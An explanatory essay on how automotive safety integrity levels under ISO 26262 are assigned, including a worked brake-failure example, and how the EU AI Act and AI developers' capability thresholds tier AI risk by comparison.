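# Automotive Safety Integrity Levels as a Precedent for Tiering AI Risk

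## How carmakers rate a hazard

An Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) is a grade that engineers assign to the safety requirements on a vehicle's electronics. The grades run from A, the lowest, to D, the highest. A further rating below A, quality management (QM), covers functions whose faults pose so little risk that a carmaker's ordinary quality processes are enough. Engineers determine the grade by assessing how badly a failure could injure people, how often the vehicle is in a situation where the failure would matter, and how likely the driver or anyone else is to avoid the harm. Higher grades require stricter development, testing and review. The rules are in ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) first published in 2011.

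AI now has graded schemes of its own. The EU AI Act sorts AI systems and models into categories with different duties. Several AI developers publish safety frameworks that name dangerous abilities a model might acquire and the safeguards that must then be in place. Both broadly follow the same principle as the ASIL, that greater risk should bring heavier obligations, but neither determines its tiers the way a brake engineer does. The automotive method has been used across a whole industry for some fifteen years, so it is an obvious comparison for the AI schemes.

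### The standard and its parent

Under ISO 26262, a hazard is a potential source of harm caused by malfunctioning electrical or electronic systems, and harm means physical injury or damage to people's health. Damage to the car itself doesn't count (Schildbach, 2018, *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles*). Risk combines the probability of the harm with its severity. Since nobody can remove all risk, the aim is the absence of "unreasonable risk", meaning risk that a society's moral norms would make unacceptable in the context. This definition is rather vague, and Van Eikema Hommes (2016) found no further one in *Assessment of Safety Standards for Automotive Electronic Control Systems*, which compares six standards and was written for the US road safety regulator. In practice, the integrity level serves as the definition by specifying how much assurance a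 safety function needs, given the risk it guards against.

Carmakers took the integrity level from IEC 61508, a general standard for automatic protection systems that the International Electrotechnical Commission began publishing in 1998 and that any industry can use. The standard has four Safety Integrity Levels, SIL 1 to SIL 4, each with a band of tolerable failure probability. In a chemical plant, for example, a reactor may have a separate shutdown system that acts only when something goes wrong. Engineers estimate the reactor's risk, decide how much they must reduce it, and give the shutdown system a SIL that matches the reduction they need from it.

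A car's safety equipment can rarely be separated from its hazardous equipment, because faults in the brakes and steering that keep people safe can also kill them. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018) presents the ISO 26262 series as the adaptation of IEC 61508 to the electrical and electronic systems of road vehicles. *Risk Management Core* (2023) observes that ISO 26262 merges the reduction of a risk with the integrity of whatever reduces it when an ASIL is determined. ISO 26262 offers no conversion between ASILs and SILs, although suppliers' literature often puts ASIL D beside SIL 3.

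The first edition of ISO 26262 covered passenger cars up to 3.5 tonnes. The second, published in December 2018, added trucks, buses, trailers and motorcycles. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) still treats the second edition as the functional-safety baseline for production vehicles, though ISO now lists the part on hazard analysis as due for revision. The standard is not law in the United States or the European Union, but it has indirect legal weight. In some countries, including Germany, a carmaker can escape liability for a defect by proving that it could not have found or avoided the defect with the technology of the time, and Schildbach reports that ISO 26262 counts as a more or less complete record of that technology.

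ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions and leaves out what ISO calls nominal performance, meaning how well a system does its job when nothing has broken. It does not cover a camera that works as designed but fails to recognise a pedestrian in fog. A companion standard, ISO 21448, covers such cases under the name "safety of the intended functionality". Van Eikema Hommes thought the restriction a weakness even for ordinary cars, since two systems can each work as designed and still be unsafe in combination.

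### From a function to a list of hazardous events

The analysis begins with a description of the function under study, which the standard calls the "item". An item has at least one sensor, one controller and one actuator. At this stage engineers describe only what the item does for the vehicle as a whole, where its limits lie and what it interacts with, not its hardware or code. According to *Deriving a representative variant for the functional safety development* (2020), the hazard analysis also leaves out the item's internal safety mechanisms. A brake system with a backup circuit therefore gets the same rating as one without. The rating decides how good the protection has to be, so if the backup could lower the rating, engineers would lose their reason for fitting it.

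Next they list the ways in which the item can malfunction. The standard suggests brainstorming, checklists, quality records, field studies and failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), which works upwards from the possible failures of each part. Another common technique applies a fixed list of guidewords to every function. For the function "slow the car when the driver presses the pedal", the guidewords yield no braking, too much braking, too little braking, braking at the wrong moment, braking without a request, and brakes that stay on. For a conventional hydraulic brake system, this can produce well over a hundred malfunctions, which they then group into fewer than a dozen vehicle-level hazards, such as "the car slows less than the driver commands". Van Eikema Hommes reasonably objects that brainstorming and checklists rely on what the experts have experienced and remember, so they are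 weakest where a technology is new.

Engineers rate a hazard only in combination with an operating situation, because losing the brakes on a motorway carries a different risk from losing them in a driveway. They call each combination a hazardous event. They define the situations by variables such as speed, type of road, surface, traffic and the presence of pedestrians, and the list for a brake system can run to a couple of hundred.

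When carmakers rate a hazard, they assume the rest of the car works, so the same physical motion can get different ratings depending on which system causes it. If an electronic fault makes the car swerve, the swerve may get a lower rating as a brake-system hazard (one wheel brakes when it shouldn't) than as a steering hazard, because the driver can still use the steering wheel to correct a swerve caused by the brakes. An ASIL is meaningful only for a hazard of a particular item in a particular situation.

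Engineers write a safety goal for every hazardous event rated above QM, for instance "the car shall not lose braking on all wheels". Safety goals are the top-level requirements, and *Architecting Safe Automated Driving with Legacy Platforms* (2020) describes all safety requirements in the rest of the life cycle as derived from them.

### Severity, exposure and controllability

Carmakers rate each hazardous event for severity (S), exposure (E) and controllability (C), using the classes in the table. The figures in the last column come from an informative annex to the ISO standard, so they are guidance rather than requirements.

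| Class | Meaning | Guidance figure |
|---|---|---|
| S0 | No injuries | |
| S1 | Minor to moderate injuries | |
| S2 | Serious injuries, some of them a threat to life, which the victim will probably survive | |
| S3 | Injuries that kill the victim or may well do so | |
| E0 | Situation practically never arises | |
| E1 | Very low probability | Less than once a year for most drivers |
| E2 | Low probability | Under 1% of operating time, or a few times a year |
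| E3 | Medium probability | 1% to 10% of operating time, or once a month or more |
| E4 | High probability | Over 10% of operating time, or nearly every drive |
| C0 | Controllable in general | |
| C1 | Simply controllable | At least 99% of drivers or others avoid the harm |
| C2 | Normally controllable | 90% to 99% avoid it |
| C3 | Difficult or impossible to control | Fewer than 90% avoid it |

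Severity concerns anyone at risk, inside or outside the vehicle. For collisions, engineers can use crash statistics. *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023), which adapts the method to automated driving, describes estimating severity from the type of collision and the change of velocity it causes. *SAFARI* (2026), a benchmark that tests how well language models perform this analysis, compares them with a much cruder non-AI rule. The rule assigns S3 to a speed difference of 30 km/h or more, S2 from 15 up to 30, S1 to anything positive below 15, and S0 to none. It illustrates that severity depends mostly on speed difference, but it agreed poorly with the benchmark's own ASILs (scoring 0.171 out of 1 on a measure that averages accuracy over the levels), so it shouldn't be used to rate a car.

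Exposure is the rating people most often misread. *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) quotes the definition, which describes a vehicle in circumstances that can be "hazardous if coincident with the failure mode under analysis". The engineer therefore estimates how often the situation occurs. Kugler Maag, a consultancy, tells its clients that exposure has nothing to do with how often the fault occurs. Driving situations are much the same for every manufacturer, so engineers need not estimate their frequency afresh. The German Association of the Automotive Industry has gathered statistics on them and publishes a catalogue of situations with an exposure class for each.

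The guidance allows exposure to be rated by duration or by frequency, and the two can produce different ratings. Reversing into a parking space might be E2 or E3 by duration, because it takes up a small share of the time a car spends moving, but it is E4 by frequency, because it is part of nearly every trip. Duration is the sensible measure when harm requires the car to be in the situation at the moment the fault occurs, and frequency is when the fault can go unnoticed until the situation reveals it.

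Controllability is the estimated chance that the people involved avoid the harm by reacting in time. The estimate assumes an average driver who is fit to drive and has standard training. It also includes other people's reactions, and Kugler Maag gives the example of a pedestrian who jumps out of the way. The percentages in the table should in principle come from experiments, but engineers assign the class in the concept phase, before anyone has designed the warning light or the pedal feel on which the driver's reaction will depend.

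### Adding the ratings up

The standard gives the ASIL for each combination of the three ratings in a 36-cell table. The full table is below, with the sum S + E + C in brackets after each level.

| | | C1 | C2 | C3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | E1 | QM (3) | QM (4) | QM (5) |
| S1 | E2 | QM (4) | QM (5) | QM (6) |
| S1 | E3 | QM (5) | QM (6) | A (7) |
| S1 | E4 | QM (6) | A (7) | B (8) |
| S2 | E1 | QM (4) | QM (5) | QM (6) |
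| S2 | E2 | QM (5) | QM (6) | A (7) |
| S2 | E3 | QM (6) | A (7) | B (8) |
| S2 | E4 | A (7) | B (8) | C (9) |
| S3 | E1 | QM (5) | QM (6) | A (7) |
| S3 | E2 | QM (6) | A (7) | B (8) |
| S3 | E3 | A (7) | B (8) | C (9) |
| S3 | E4 | B (8) | C (9) | D (10) |

Schildbach states the rule as a sum of the three ratings, where 10 gives D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B, 7 gives A, and anything less gives QM. An event with a zero in any rating also gets QM, regardless of its sum. Of the table's 36 cells, 18 are QM, eight are A, six are B, three are C, and one is D.

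Adding the class numbers makes some sense because it roughly multiplies the quantities behind them, as adding exponents does. From E2 upwards, each exposure class represents roughly ten times as much driving time as the class below, and each controllability class represents roughly ten times as many drivers who fail to avoid the harm. Severity has no such scale. When the committee drew up the table, it gave a step from S2 to S3 the same weight as a tenfold change in exposure, which is a judgment about how bad death is compared with serious injury.

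The sum also lets a good score on one rating offset a bad score on another. An event that could kill somebody can therefore end up at any level. Of the twelve S3 cells, three are QM, three A, three B, two C and one D. Van Eikema Hommes gives an example involving adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car in front. A driver leaves the motorway on a tight exit ramp with the system still on, the forward radar loses sight of the traffic around the bend, and the car may run into the vehicle ahead. She reads the standard's guidance as giving S3 for the collision, E2 for exit ramps and C0 or C1 for "unavailability of a driver assisting system". The sum is at most 6, so a potentially fatal event is rated QM. She adds that the rating for the hazard as a whole could still be higher once the engineers have gone through the other driving situations. She questions the C rating because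 she could not see what evidence shows that nearly all drivers would cope, and aviation offers plenty of cases in which people who share control with an automatic system do not.

She proposes handling missing data by rating hazards on severity alone, as the aviation software standard DO-178C does. This amounts to assuming the worst for exposure and controllability, which leaves only the bottom right cell of each severity block in the table: B for S1, C for S2, and D for S3. The method would be simple and hard to game, but it would rate every possible cause of a fatal crash D, including those that almost any driver could easily control. Some in the industry also object to the cost.

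Automation also raises ratings, without any change in the rules. Schildbach notes that if nobody in the car can take over, controllability is almost always rated C3. Of the twelve combinations of severity and exposure, nine are rated QM at C1 but only three at C3.

*Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (Lohn, 2020) gives examples of malfunctions at each level. Airbags that go off for no reason are rated D, as are some kinds of self-steering and unwanted braking or acceleration. Less dangerous kinds of unwanted braking and acceleration are rated C. Failed brake lights and failed front or rear cameras are rated B, and the loss of both rear lights is rated A.

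### Losing the brakes

The example below takes one hazard through the whole procedure. The item is the brake system, the malfunction is "no braking force", and the hazard at vehicle level is loss of braking on all wheels. The ratings are illustrative, and a carmaker would have to justify each of them.

| Situation | S | E | C | Sum | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast road, slower traffic ahead | 3 | 4 | 3 | 10 | D |
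| Parking, another car behind | 1 | 4 | 2 | 7 | A |
| Parking, pedestrian behind | 2 | 4 | 2 | 8 | B |

On the fast road, the car is going much faster than the traffic it hits, so the injuries may well be fatal (S3). Cars spend much more than a tenth of their operating time on such roads (E4). The driver has a few seconds to think of using the parking brake, the gears or the hard shoulder, and probably fewer than nine in ten would manage it (C3). This is the only combination in the table that gives D.

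At parking speed, the same fault causes a bump. Injuries are light at worst, and most drivers have time to pull the parking brake or steer into something soft. Nearly every trip includes some parking, so exposure stays at E4. The result is level A, though an engineer who rated controllability C1 would get QM. If a pedestrian is behind the car instead of another vehicle, severity goes up a class. A frail or very young pedestrian might justify S3, which would raise the level to C.

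The parking rows do not affect the outcome, however, because the safety goal "the car shall not lose braking on all wheels" covers all of these events and takes the highest level among them, which is D. Each requirement that engineers derive from the goal inherits the highest ASIL of any requirement above it. The software that reads the brake pedal therefore has to meet D even at five kilometres an hour, because the same software runs at every speed. Under strict conditions, engineers can split a D requirement between independent, redundant parts that each meet a lower level.

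Under the worst-case rule, adding harmless situations to the list does not lower a level. But if the engineers overlook one dangerous situation, the level can be too low, and nobody can tell from the sum that anything is missing.

How engineers word the hazard also matters. In a dissertation on brakes that work electrically at every wheel, without hydraulics, Schrade found that such a system must guarantee low decelerations at ASIL D. This is probably because drivers need gentle braking on every trip, and a car that can still brake gently has not lost its brakes altogether. Drivers need full emergency braking less often. A single broad goal such as "the brakes shall work" would hide this difference between gentle and emergency braking, which engineers can use.

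### Why the likelihood of the fault is missing

None of the three ratings covers how likely the brakes are to fail, which is strange for a measure of risk. By contrast, the US military's system-safety standard, MIL-STD-882E, rates hardware by combining severity with the probability of the mishap.

*Development and Validation of Functional Model of a Cruise Control System* (2016) argues that hazard analysis should take into account how often the triggers of a fault occur. The study rated some hazardous events ASIL C, mostly because cars spend so much time on highways and city roads, even though the faults that would cause those events are very seldom triggered. According to the paper, an unnecessarily high level adds safety tests, complexity and development time.

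Part of the complaint is fair under the standard's own terms. The paper observes that cars rarely travel at high speed on city roads because of speed limits and corners. That is a fact about the driving situation, so the proper response is to rate "city road at high speed" instead of "city road". But an engineer who divided situations finely enough could lower any exposure rating to E1, and the standard forbids a degree of detail that lowers the ASIL inappropriately.

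Engineers leave the likelihood of the fault itself out of the ASIL because the ASIL determines how hard the carmaker must work to prevent that fault. If they counted the fault's rarity, a well-built cruise controller would get a low rating, which would call for only modest care, and the next controller, built with modest care, would fail more often. Instead, they assume the fault occurs and rate exposure, severity and controllability. The resulting ASIL sets how rigorous development must be, how independent the people who check it must be and, for hardware, what failure rate is tolerable.

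There is also a practical reason to leave the probability of failure out of the rating. At the concept stage the system does not exist, so it has no failure record, and the record of an older design may mislead. Software adds another problem, because components wear out at some average rate, but a programming error is present from the day someone makes it and appears whenever the right inputs occur. Van Eikema Hommes cites DO-178C and MIL-STD-882E for the point that one cannot assign probabilities to software errors as one can to random hardware failures. Software accounts for much of what goes wrong in a modern car, so a scheme that required those probabilities would have had to use invented figures.

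The omission is harder to defend when the hazard comes from something other than a fault, and ISO 21448 does not repeat it. When a camera misreads a road sign in low sun, the low sun triggers the hazard, and careful development cannot change how often that condition occurs. *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation* identifies a fourth factor in ISO 21448, "occurrence", the probability of encountering such triggering conditions, and criticizes both standards for not defining the term.

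### Comparisons with AI

ISO/PAS 8800 tailors ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to AI components inside vehicles. The comparison with AI in general came from outside the car industry. Lohn, at Georgetown University, appears to have been among the first to make it, in 2020. He thought AI developers talked about testing and certifying their systems without knowing much about the standards that certified systems meet, and that integrity levels from cars, aircraft and industrial plant could give them a rough guide to reliability. For that purpose he treated the levels as tolerable failure rates, though he admitted that this does the standards a disservice.

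He found that image classifiers fell far short of the reliability that safety standards require. On ImageNet, a standard set of test pictures, the best classifiers of the time had the right label among their top five guesses in at most just under 99% of cases. That is more than one failure in a hundred uses, on pictures drawn from the same source as the training data. A classifier handling ten images a second would need an accuracy of 99.999997% to meet even aviation's least strict hourly failure rate, and the lowest automotive level is a thousand times stricter. He concluded that AI "is facing a reliability challenge" rather than one of testing. His figures are from 2020, and classifiers have improved since. He also saw a way around the problem that follows the logic of ISO 26262. Where a human can take over, controllability is high and a lower level is enough, but this helps less as the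 system becomes more automatic.

Writers on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, have used the comparison to consider how much evidence a safety case needs. In a safety case, a developer lays out its reasoning and evidence for believing that people can use a system safely. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) points out that ISO 26262 can define the appropriate rigour for a given level of risk in car electronics. Frontier AI has no such standard, so each developer has to decide for itself. This use of the comparison is closer than Lohn's to the way carmakers use an ASIL, and it avoids the awkwardness of estimating an hourly failure rate for a model whose danger is that somebody might use it to plan a cyberattack.

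*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) suggests that frontier AI may already have a counterpart to the integrity level in the levels that developers set for themselves, such as Anthropic's AI Safety Levels and Google DeepMind's Critical Capability Levels. The paper mentions safety engineers' long-standing reservations about safety integrity levels (SILs) but still considers equivalent standards for AI worth pursuing. It also notes that industry standards tend to underpin SILs, whereas the developers' levels rest on voluntary commitments.

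## How the EU AI Act sorts AI systems and models

The EU AI Act is binding law, unlike ISO 26262 and the levels that AI developers set for themselves. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties phase in until 2028. Article 3(2) defines risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity, which is close to the carmakers' definition. To categorize its product, however, a company usually compares what the product is for with a list that the European Parliament and the Council wrote into the law. It usually doesn't have to estimate probability and severity, as an engineer does to determine an ASIL.

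### The categories and their dates

The Act distinguishes AI systems, such as chatbots or recruitment tools, from the general-purpose models that companies build them on. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), the law regulates systems by the risks they pose and models by their capabilities. It sorts systems into four categories and classifies models separately.

| Category | What puts a system or model there | What follows | Duties apply from |
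|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practices (Article 5) | A list of banned practices | Nobody may sell or use it | 2 February 2025 for the original list |
| High-risk systems (Article 6) | A safety role in a regulated product, or a listed use | Risk management, documentation, human oversight and other duties | 2 December 2027 for listed uses, 2 August 2028 for products |
| Transparency duties (Article 50) | Contact with people, or synthetic content | Disclosure and marking | 2 August 2026 |
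| Everything else | Not in any category above | Voluntary codes of conduct | No date |
| General-purpose models (Chapter V) | The model's generality, with extra duties for "systemic risk" | Documentation, copyright policy, summary of training data | 2 August 2025 |

Article 5 bans manipulative or deceptive techniques, social scoring, untargeted scraping of facial images, and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, with limited exceptions. National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness* also lists most real-time biometric identification by police in public places among the banned uses, and reports that a 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus, extended the ban to AI that generates child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. The largest fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

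Article 50 addresses risks of deception by requiring companies to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system, mark synthetic content in machine-readable form and disclose deepfakes. These duties can apply on top of the high-risk ones, so a chatbot that interviews job applicants may have to meet both sets. A car function's ASIL, by contrast, is one level on a single scale. *Label Me This* (Jones Walker, 2026) points out that disclosure is limited as a safeguard because the people most responsible for fraud are the least likely to label their work.

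The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the duties for high-risk systems, which had been due to apply from 2 August 2026 for listed uses and 2 August 2027 for products. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) attributes the delay to late technical standards and slow progress in setting up national authorities. The new dates will not move if the standards are late again. A high-risk system that reaches the market before its date comes under the duties only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A recruitment tool launched in November 2027, before its date, could therefore remain exempt for years.

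### A list in place of a rating

Annex III of the Act names eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. For each area, it lists a few specific uses, such as selecting job applicants or evaluating what students have learned, and only those uses count as high-risk under the annex.

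The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) shows how similar products can be classified differently. A system that scores a person's creditworthiness is high-risk, but one that scores companies from their balance sheets is not. The company-scoring system is not high-risk even when it assesses an owner who is backing the company's loan, because the company is the main beneficiary of the credit.

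Lawmakers weighed the severity and probability of harm when they chose the listed uses. The provider, the company that develops a system or markets it under its own name, does not weigh them again to classify it. In its draft guidelines, the Commission calls the system's intended purpose "the only relevant determinant" of whether it matches the list. A tool that ranks CVs is on the list whether a bakery uses it for ten applicants or a multinational for a million, and whether it makes mistakes often or rarely. Article 9 still requires the provider of any high-risk system to assess and manage its risks, but that assessment affects the safeguards, not the category.

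Human involvement does not lower the category either. The Commission reasons that a person in the loop cannot change the provider's intended purpose for the system, and that human oversight is a duty that follows from being high-risk. A carmaker, by contrast, gets a lower ASIL if the driver can easily avoid the harm. The Act treats human involvement more like a backup brake circuit, which doesn't affect a carmaker's rating.

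*Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* (Sovrano and Masetti, 2022) draws a similar contrast with IEC 61508, the standard from which the automotive one was adapted. IEC 61508 sets its levels by quantitative analysis, whereas the proposed Act sorted systems qualitatively into a few predefined categories. IEC 61508 also advises against AI in software at SIL 2 or above, which in practice keeps it out of many power, water and rail systems. The Act allows AI as a safety component in critical infrastructure if the provider meets the high-risk duties.

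A list classifies a system the same way in every member state and leaves companies no risk estimate to skew in their own favour. It also suits harms that are hard to quantify. A carmaker can look up how much time cars spend on motorways, but nobody has comparable data on how often unfair hiring decisions occur and how badly they hurt applicants. However, the "high-risk" category has no grades, so a tool that marks exams is classified with one that assesses asylum claims, though their possible harms differ greatly.

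Whether the list covers a system also depends heavily on its intended purpose, which is the use the provider describes in the instructions, sales material and technical documentation. Foreseeable misuse is, by definition, outside it. To stop providers avoiding the rules through vague descriptions, the European Commission proposes that if a provider presents a general-purpose system as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, its intended purpose includes them and the system is high-risk, particularly where such uses are feasible and foreseeable. Under this reading, excluding recruitment in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising shows the system sorting job applicants.

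The Commission similarly counts several AI systems, including cooperating agents, as one system when they jointly influence a decision on the list. A provider therefore cannot avoid the category by dividing a CV-ranking tool into modules that each look harmless.

### The exception for listed systems

Article 6(3) lets a provider take a listed system out of the high-risk category if it poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights. The provider need not estimate that risk from scratch, because the exception applies if the system meets any one of four conditions about its task:

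- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as turning free-form CVs into a standard format.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already finished, for instance by polishing the language of a drafted letter.
- It detects patterns in earlier decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it. A check on whether a teacher's marking has drifted would be an example.
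- It prepares for an assessment, for instance by translating or indexing the documents.

A system on the list is always high-risk if it profiles people, which means automatically processing personal data to evaluate characteristics such as their work performance, reliability or financial situation. Much recruitment and credit software therefore cannot qualify for the exception.

The four conditions are a rough proxy for likelihood, since a system whose output barely influences a decision is unlikely to cause a bad one. They do not account for severity. A translation tool qualifies in both asylum cases and school applications, though a mistranslated sentence could matter far more to an asylum seeker. Under the automotive method, that difference would raise the severity rating for the asylum case and could raise its level.

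Human involvement matters here only as evidence about the system's task. A provider may cite it to show that the system merely prepares work for someone else, but requiring a person to approve the output does not by itself qualify the system for the exemption.

The provider decides whether the exception applies. It must document its assessment before putting the system on the market, register the system, and give the documentation to a national authority on request. The Commission may add or modify conditions for the exception if there is "concrete and reliable evidence" that listed systems that don't meet the current conditions pose no significant risk. It must delete a condition if similar evidence shows this is necessary to maintain protection. None of these changes may lower the overall level of protection. These rules are in the amended text of *Article 6* on artificialintelligenceact.eu.

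### Changing the list

Article 7, which governs changes to the list, contains the Act's closest equivalent to a severity and likelihood rating. The Commission can add a use if it falls within one of the eight areas and poses a risk at least as great as that of the uses already listed. To compare the risks, it considers criteria that partly match the carmakers' ratings.

| Carmakers' rating | Nearest criteria in Article 7 |
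|---|---|
| Severity | How intense the harm could be, how many people it could affect, and whether it would fall disproportionately on one group |
| Exposure | How widely people use the system or are likely to use it |
| Controllability | Whether a person can override the system, whether those affected can opt out, and how easily someone can correct or reverse the outcome |
| No counterpart | The system's purpose, the data it processes, harm already reported, imbalances of power, benefits of use, and protection under existing law |

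The last row differs from the ASIL method in two ways. Carmakers leave the likelihood of the fault itself out of an ASIL, but the Commission considers whether a use has already caused harm or raised serious concerns that it will. The Commission also considers how large and likely the benefits are, whereas an engineer rating a braking fault does not count the convenience of cruise control.

Article 7 has no classes or weights for its criteria and no rule for combining them, so two officials could apply all of them faithfully and reach different results. The uses already on the list are also hard to use as a benchmark, because nobody has published ratings of their risk. The Commission would have to compare a new use with one such as exam grading, whose risk lawmakers judged significant but did not rate.

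The Commission must also stay within the eight areas. If AI companions for lonely people turned out to pose a serious risk, the Commission could not add a ninth area to cover them, and the Parliament and Council would have to amend the law. The Commission can remove a use only if it finds that the use no longer poses a significant risk and that removing it would not reduce overall protection. The Act provides for an annual review of the list.

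### AI inside products, including cars

An AI system is also high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that is covered by the existing EU safety laws listed in Annex I and must undergo a conformity assessment by an outside body. These laws apply to machinery, toys, lifts, medical devices, vehicles and other goods.

A component counts as a safety component if its purpose is to prevent harm or if its failure would endanger people or property. The failure test is the part of the classification rules closest to the carmaker's hazard analysis. The European Commission gives the example of AI that makes a gas heater burn more efficiently. Saving energy is not a safety function, but the AI is a safety component if the heater's design means that a malfunction could produce carbon monoxide. AI that only schedules heating around the household's habits is not a safety component,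 because its failure would lead to discomfort or a higher bill. The Omnibus added much of this distinction to Article 6.

The Act uses the requirement for an outside assessment as a proxy for the size of the risk. EU lawmakers generally require one when a product is complex or dangerous, and the Act adopts that judgment without revisiting it. Again, someone other than the provider has weighed the risk, in this case the lawmakers who wrote the rules on lifts or toys. Some of these laws let a manufacturer check its own product if it follows official standards, but choosing that option doesn't remove the AI from the high-risk category.

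Cars come under this route. The Commission gives the example of lane assistance, which a provider may intend to make driving more pleasant, but which may be a safety component because a malfunction that steers the car into a collision would endanger people. However, EU vehicle law is in Section B of Annex I, along with the laws on aircraft and trains. Only Article 6(1), Articles 102 to 109 and Article 112 of the Act apply to AI in Section B products. The high-risk duties that a maker of AI for lifts must meet therefore do not apply directly to a carmaker.

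Cars are subject to type approval instead of the Act's high-risk requirements. Under type approval, a national authority certifies a type of vehicle against technical rules before the manufacturer may sell it. Articles 102 to 109 amend the vehicle laws and others in Section B of Annex I so that the Commission must take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes new rules under those laws. The requirements may therefore eventually apply to cars through vehicle law. For now, an engineer who rates lane assistance still uses ISO 26262, and the Act's classification changes little about the work. By contrast, Annex III lists AI that manages road traffic under critical infrastructure, so the full high-risk duties apply to it.

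### General-purpose models with systemic risk

A general-purpose model has no single intended purpose to compare with a list, so the Act classifies it differently. Under Article 51, a model has "systemic risk" if it has high-impact capabilities or if the Commission designates it as having equivalent capabilities or impact. A model is presumed to qualify if its developer used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps on a computer) to train it.

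A model above the threshold is presumed to pose systemic risk, but its developer can argue that it exceptionally does not. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, using criteria in Annex XIII. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, list these as the number of parameters, the size or quality of the training data, the training computation, the kinds of input and output, benchmark results and autonomy, and market reach. A model with at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU is presumed to have market impact. Kierans and colleagues find it unclear what, apart from that number of users and the model's size, would lead the Commission to call a model's capabilities high-impact.

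Under the EU AI Act, a system that evaluates job candidates is high-risk because of its use, while the model underneath may pose systemic risk because of its capabilities, regardless of how it is used and possibly before anyone deploys it. Developers of models that pose systemic risk must evaluate them and mitigate those risks, and the EU Code of Practice asks these developers to define their own risk tiers.

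Training computation is a practical measure because the developer can count it and can usually predict it before training begins. But it measures neither the probability nor the severity of harm, and its link to danger is loose. A developer that trains more efficiently can produce an equally capable model with fewer operations, and two models trained with the same number of operations may differ greatly in how much they would help somebody attack a computer network. The threshold works better as a trigger for closer examination than as a rating, and Article 51 partly treats it that way by making it a presumption.

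### How reliably firms can place their systems

If a provider only has to compare its product with a list, classification ought to be simple. The evidence is limited, but it suggests that it often isn't. In *AI Act* (2023), appliedAI, a German initiative that promotes the use of AI in companies, classified 106 AI systems from ordinary business functions such as purchasing, marketing and human resources. The results were:

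| Classification | Systems | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Possibly prohibited | 1 | 1% |
| High-risk | 19 | 18% |
| Low-risk | 44 | 42% |
| Unclear | 42 | 40% |

The true share of high-risk systems could therefore be anywhere from 18% to 58%. Nine of the ten human resources systems were high-risk and 13 of the 14 marketing systems were low-risk, but seven of the ten accounting and finance systems were unclear.

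The study used drafts of the Act, so its percentages are a poor guide to the current law. Its list of causes is more relevant. The classifiers did not know which definition of critical infrastructure or safety component to use, how to distinguish allocating a task from recommending one, or when a company that must report suspected fraud acts on behalf of the police. They also asked whether AI in a safety-critical function is still a safety component if a redundant mechanism would take over when it failed. Carmakers would ignore such a mechanism when assigning the rating.

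The Commission's draft guidelines answer some of these questions. They confirm that the Act's definition of a safety component applies in every sector, regardless of how other laws define the term, and that "on behalf of" covers private firms to which an authority outsources work. Their gas heater example depends on whether the product's design allows a malfunction to cause harm, which suggests that a backup might affect a system's classification. That would be the opposite of the automotive rule, but one example is weak evidence.

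Article 6(5) required the Commission to issue the guidelines by 2 February 2026, but it did not publish a draft until 19 May. EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026), a newsletter, reports that the consultation runs until 23 July and that the Commission plans to adopt the final version by the end of the year. The final version will not be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

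A larger study, appliedAI Institute's *Risky Business or Safe Bets?*, used the final text of the Act but not the draft guidelines. It covered 628 German AI startups and 2,451 uses of their products. Five language models classified each use by majority vote from descriptions on the web, and two experienced reviewers checked the results. They could not classify 69 startups (11%). Of the other 559, 142 (25.4%) had at least one high-risk use, 147 (26.3%) had transparency duties at most, and 270 (48.3%) were low-risk.

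The two studies looked at different products and followed different procedures, so the fall in unclear cases from 40% to 11% is not a clean measure of progress. The remaining cases were often unclear because the product description left out relevant facts. Software that plans shifts from forecasts of customer numbers may be low-risk, but it can easily become high-risk if it uses employees' characteristics. Predictive maintenance may be low-risk for factory machines and high-risk for wind turbines. A provider would know more about its product than a researcher reading its website, so the 11% may overstate how hard firms find it to classify their products.

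The Commission predicted in 2021 that 5% to 15% of AI applications would be high-risk, and the appliedAI Institute concludes that this was too low. The comparison is weaker than it looks because the Commission counted applications, while the study counts startups by their riskiest product. If each of the 142 high-risk startups had only one high-risk use, such uses would make up about 6% of the 2,451 uses, which is within the Commission's range. The study also ignored the exception in Article 6(3), so some of the 142 startups may not be high-risk.

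The language models agreed with the reviewed answers for 501 of the 559 startups, or 89.6%. They erred by rating too many startups high-risk. They gave 197 startups that rating, including all 142 that the reviewers accepted as high-risk. The agreement rate probably overstates the method's accuracy, since the reviewers started from the models' answers and the count excluded the 69 hardest cases.

Neither study had independent experts classify the same systems with full information, a test that would show how much the Act's categories depend on who applies them. The 2023 study invited the EU institutions to run a similar test by classifying its unclear cases themselves and checking whether they agreed with one another.

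## How AI developers set capability thresholds

The EU AI Act leaves developers of the most capable general-purpose models to define their own risk tiers. Several had already done so before the law came into force, in safety frameworks built around capability thresholds. A capability threshold describes in advance something dangerous that a model might be able to do, such as helping a person with an ordinary science degree make a biological weapon. When tests suggest that a model can do it, the developer must apply the safeguards its framework sets for that level.

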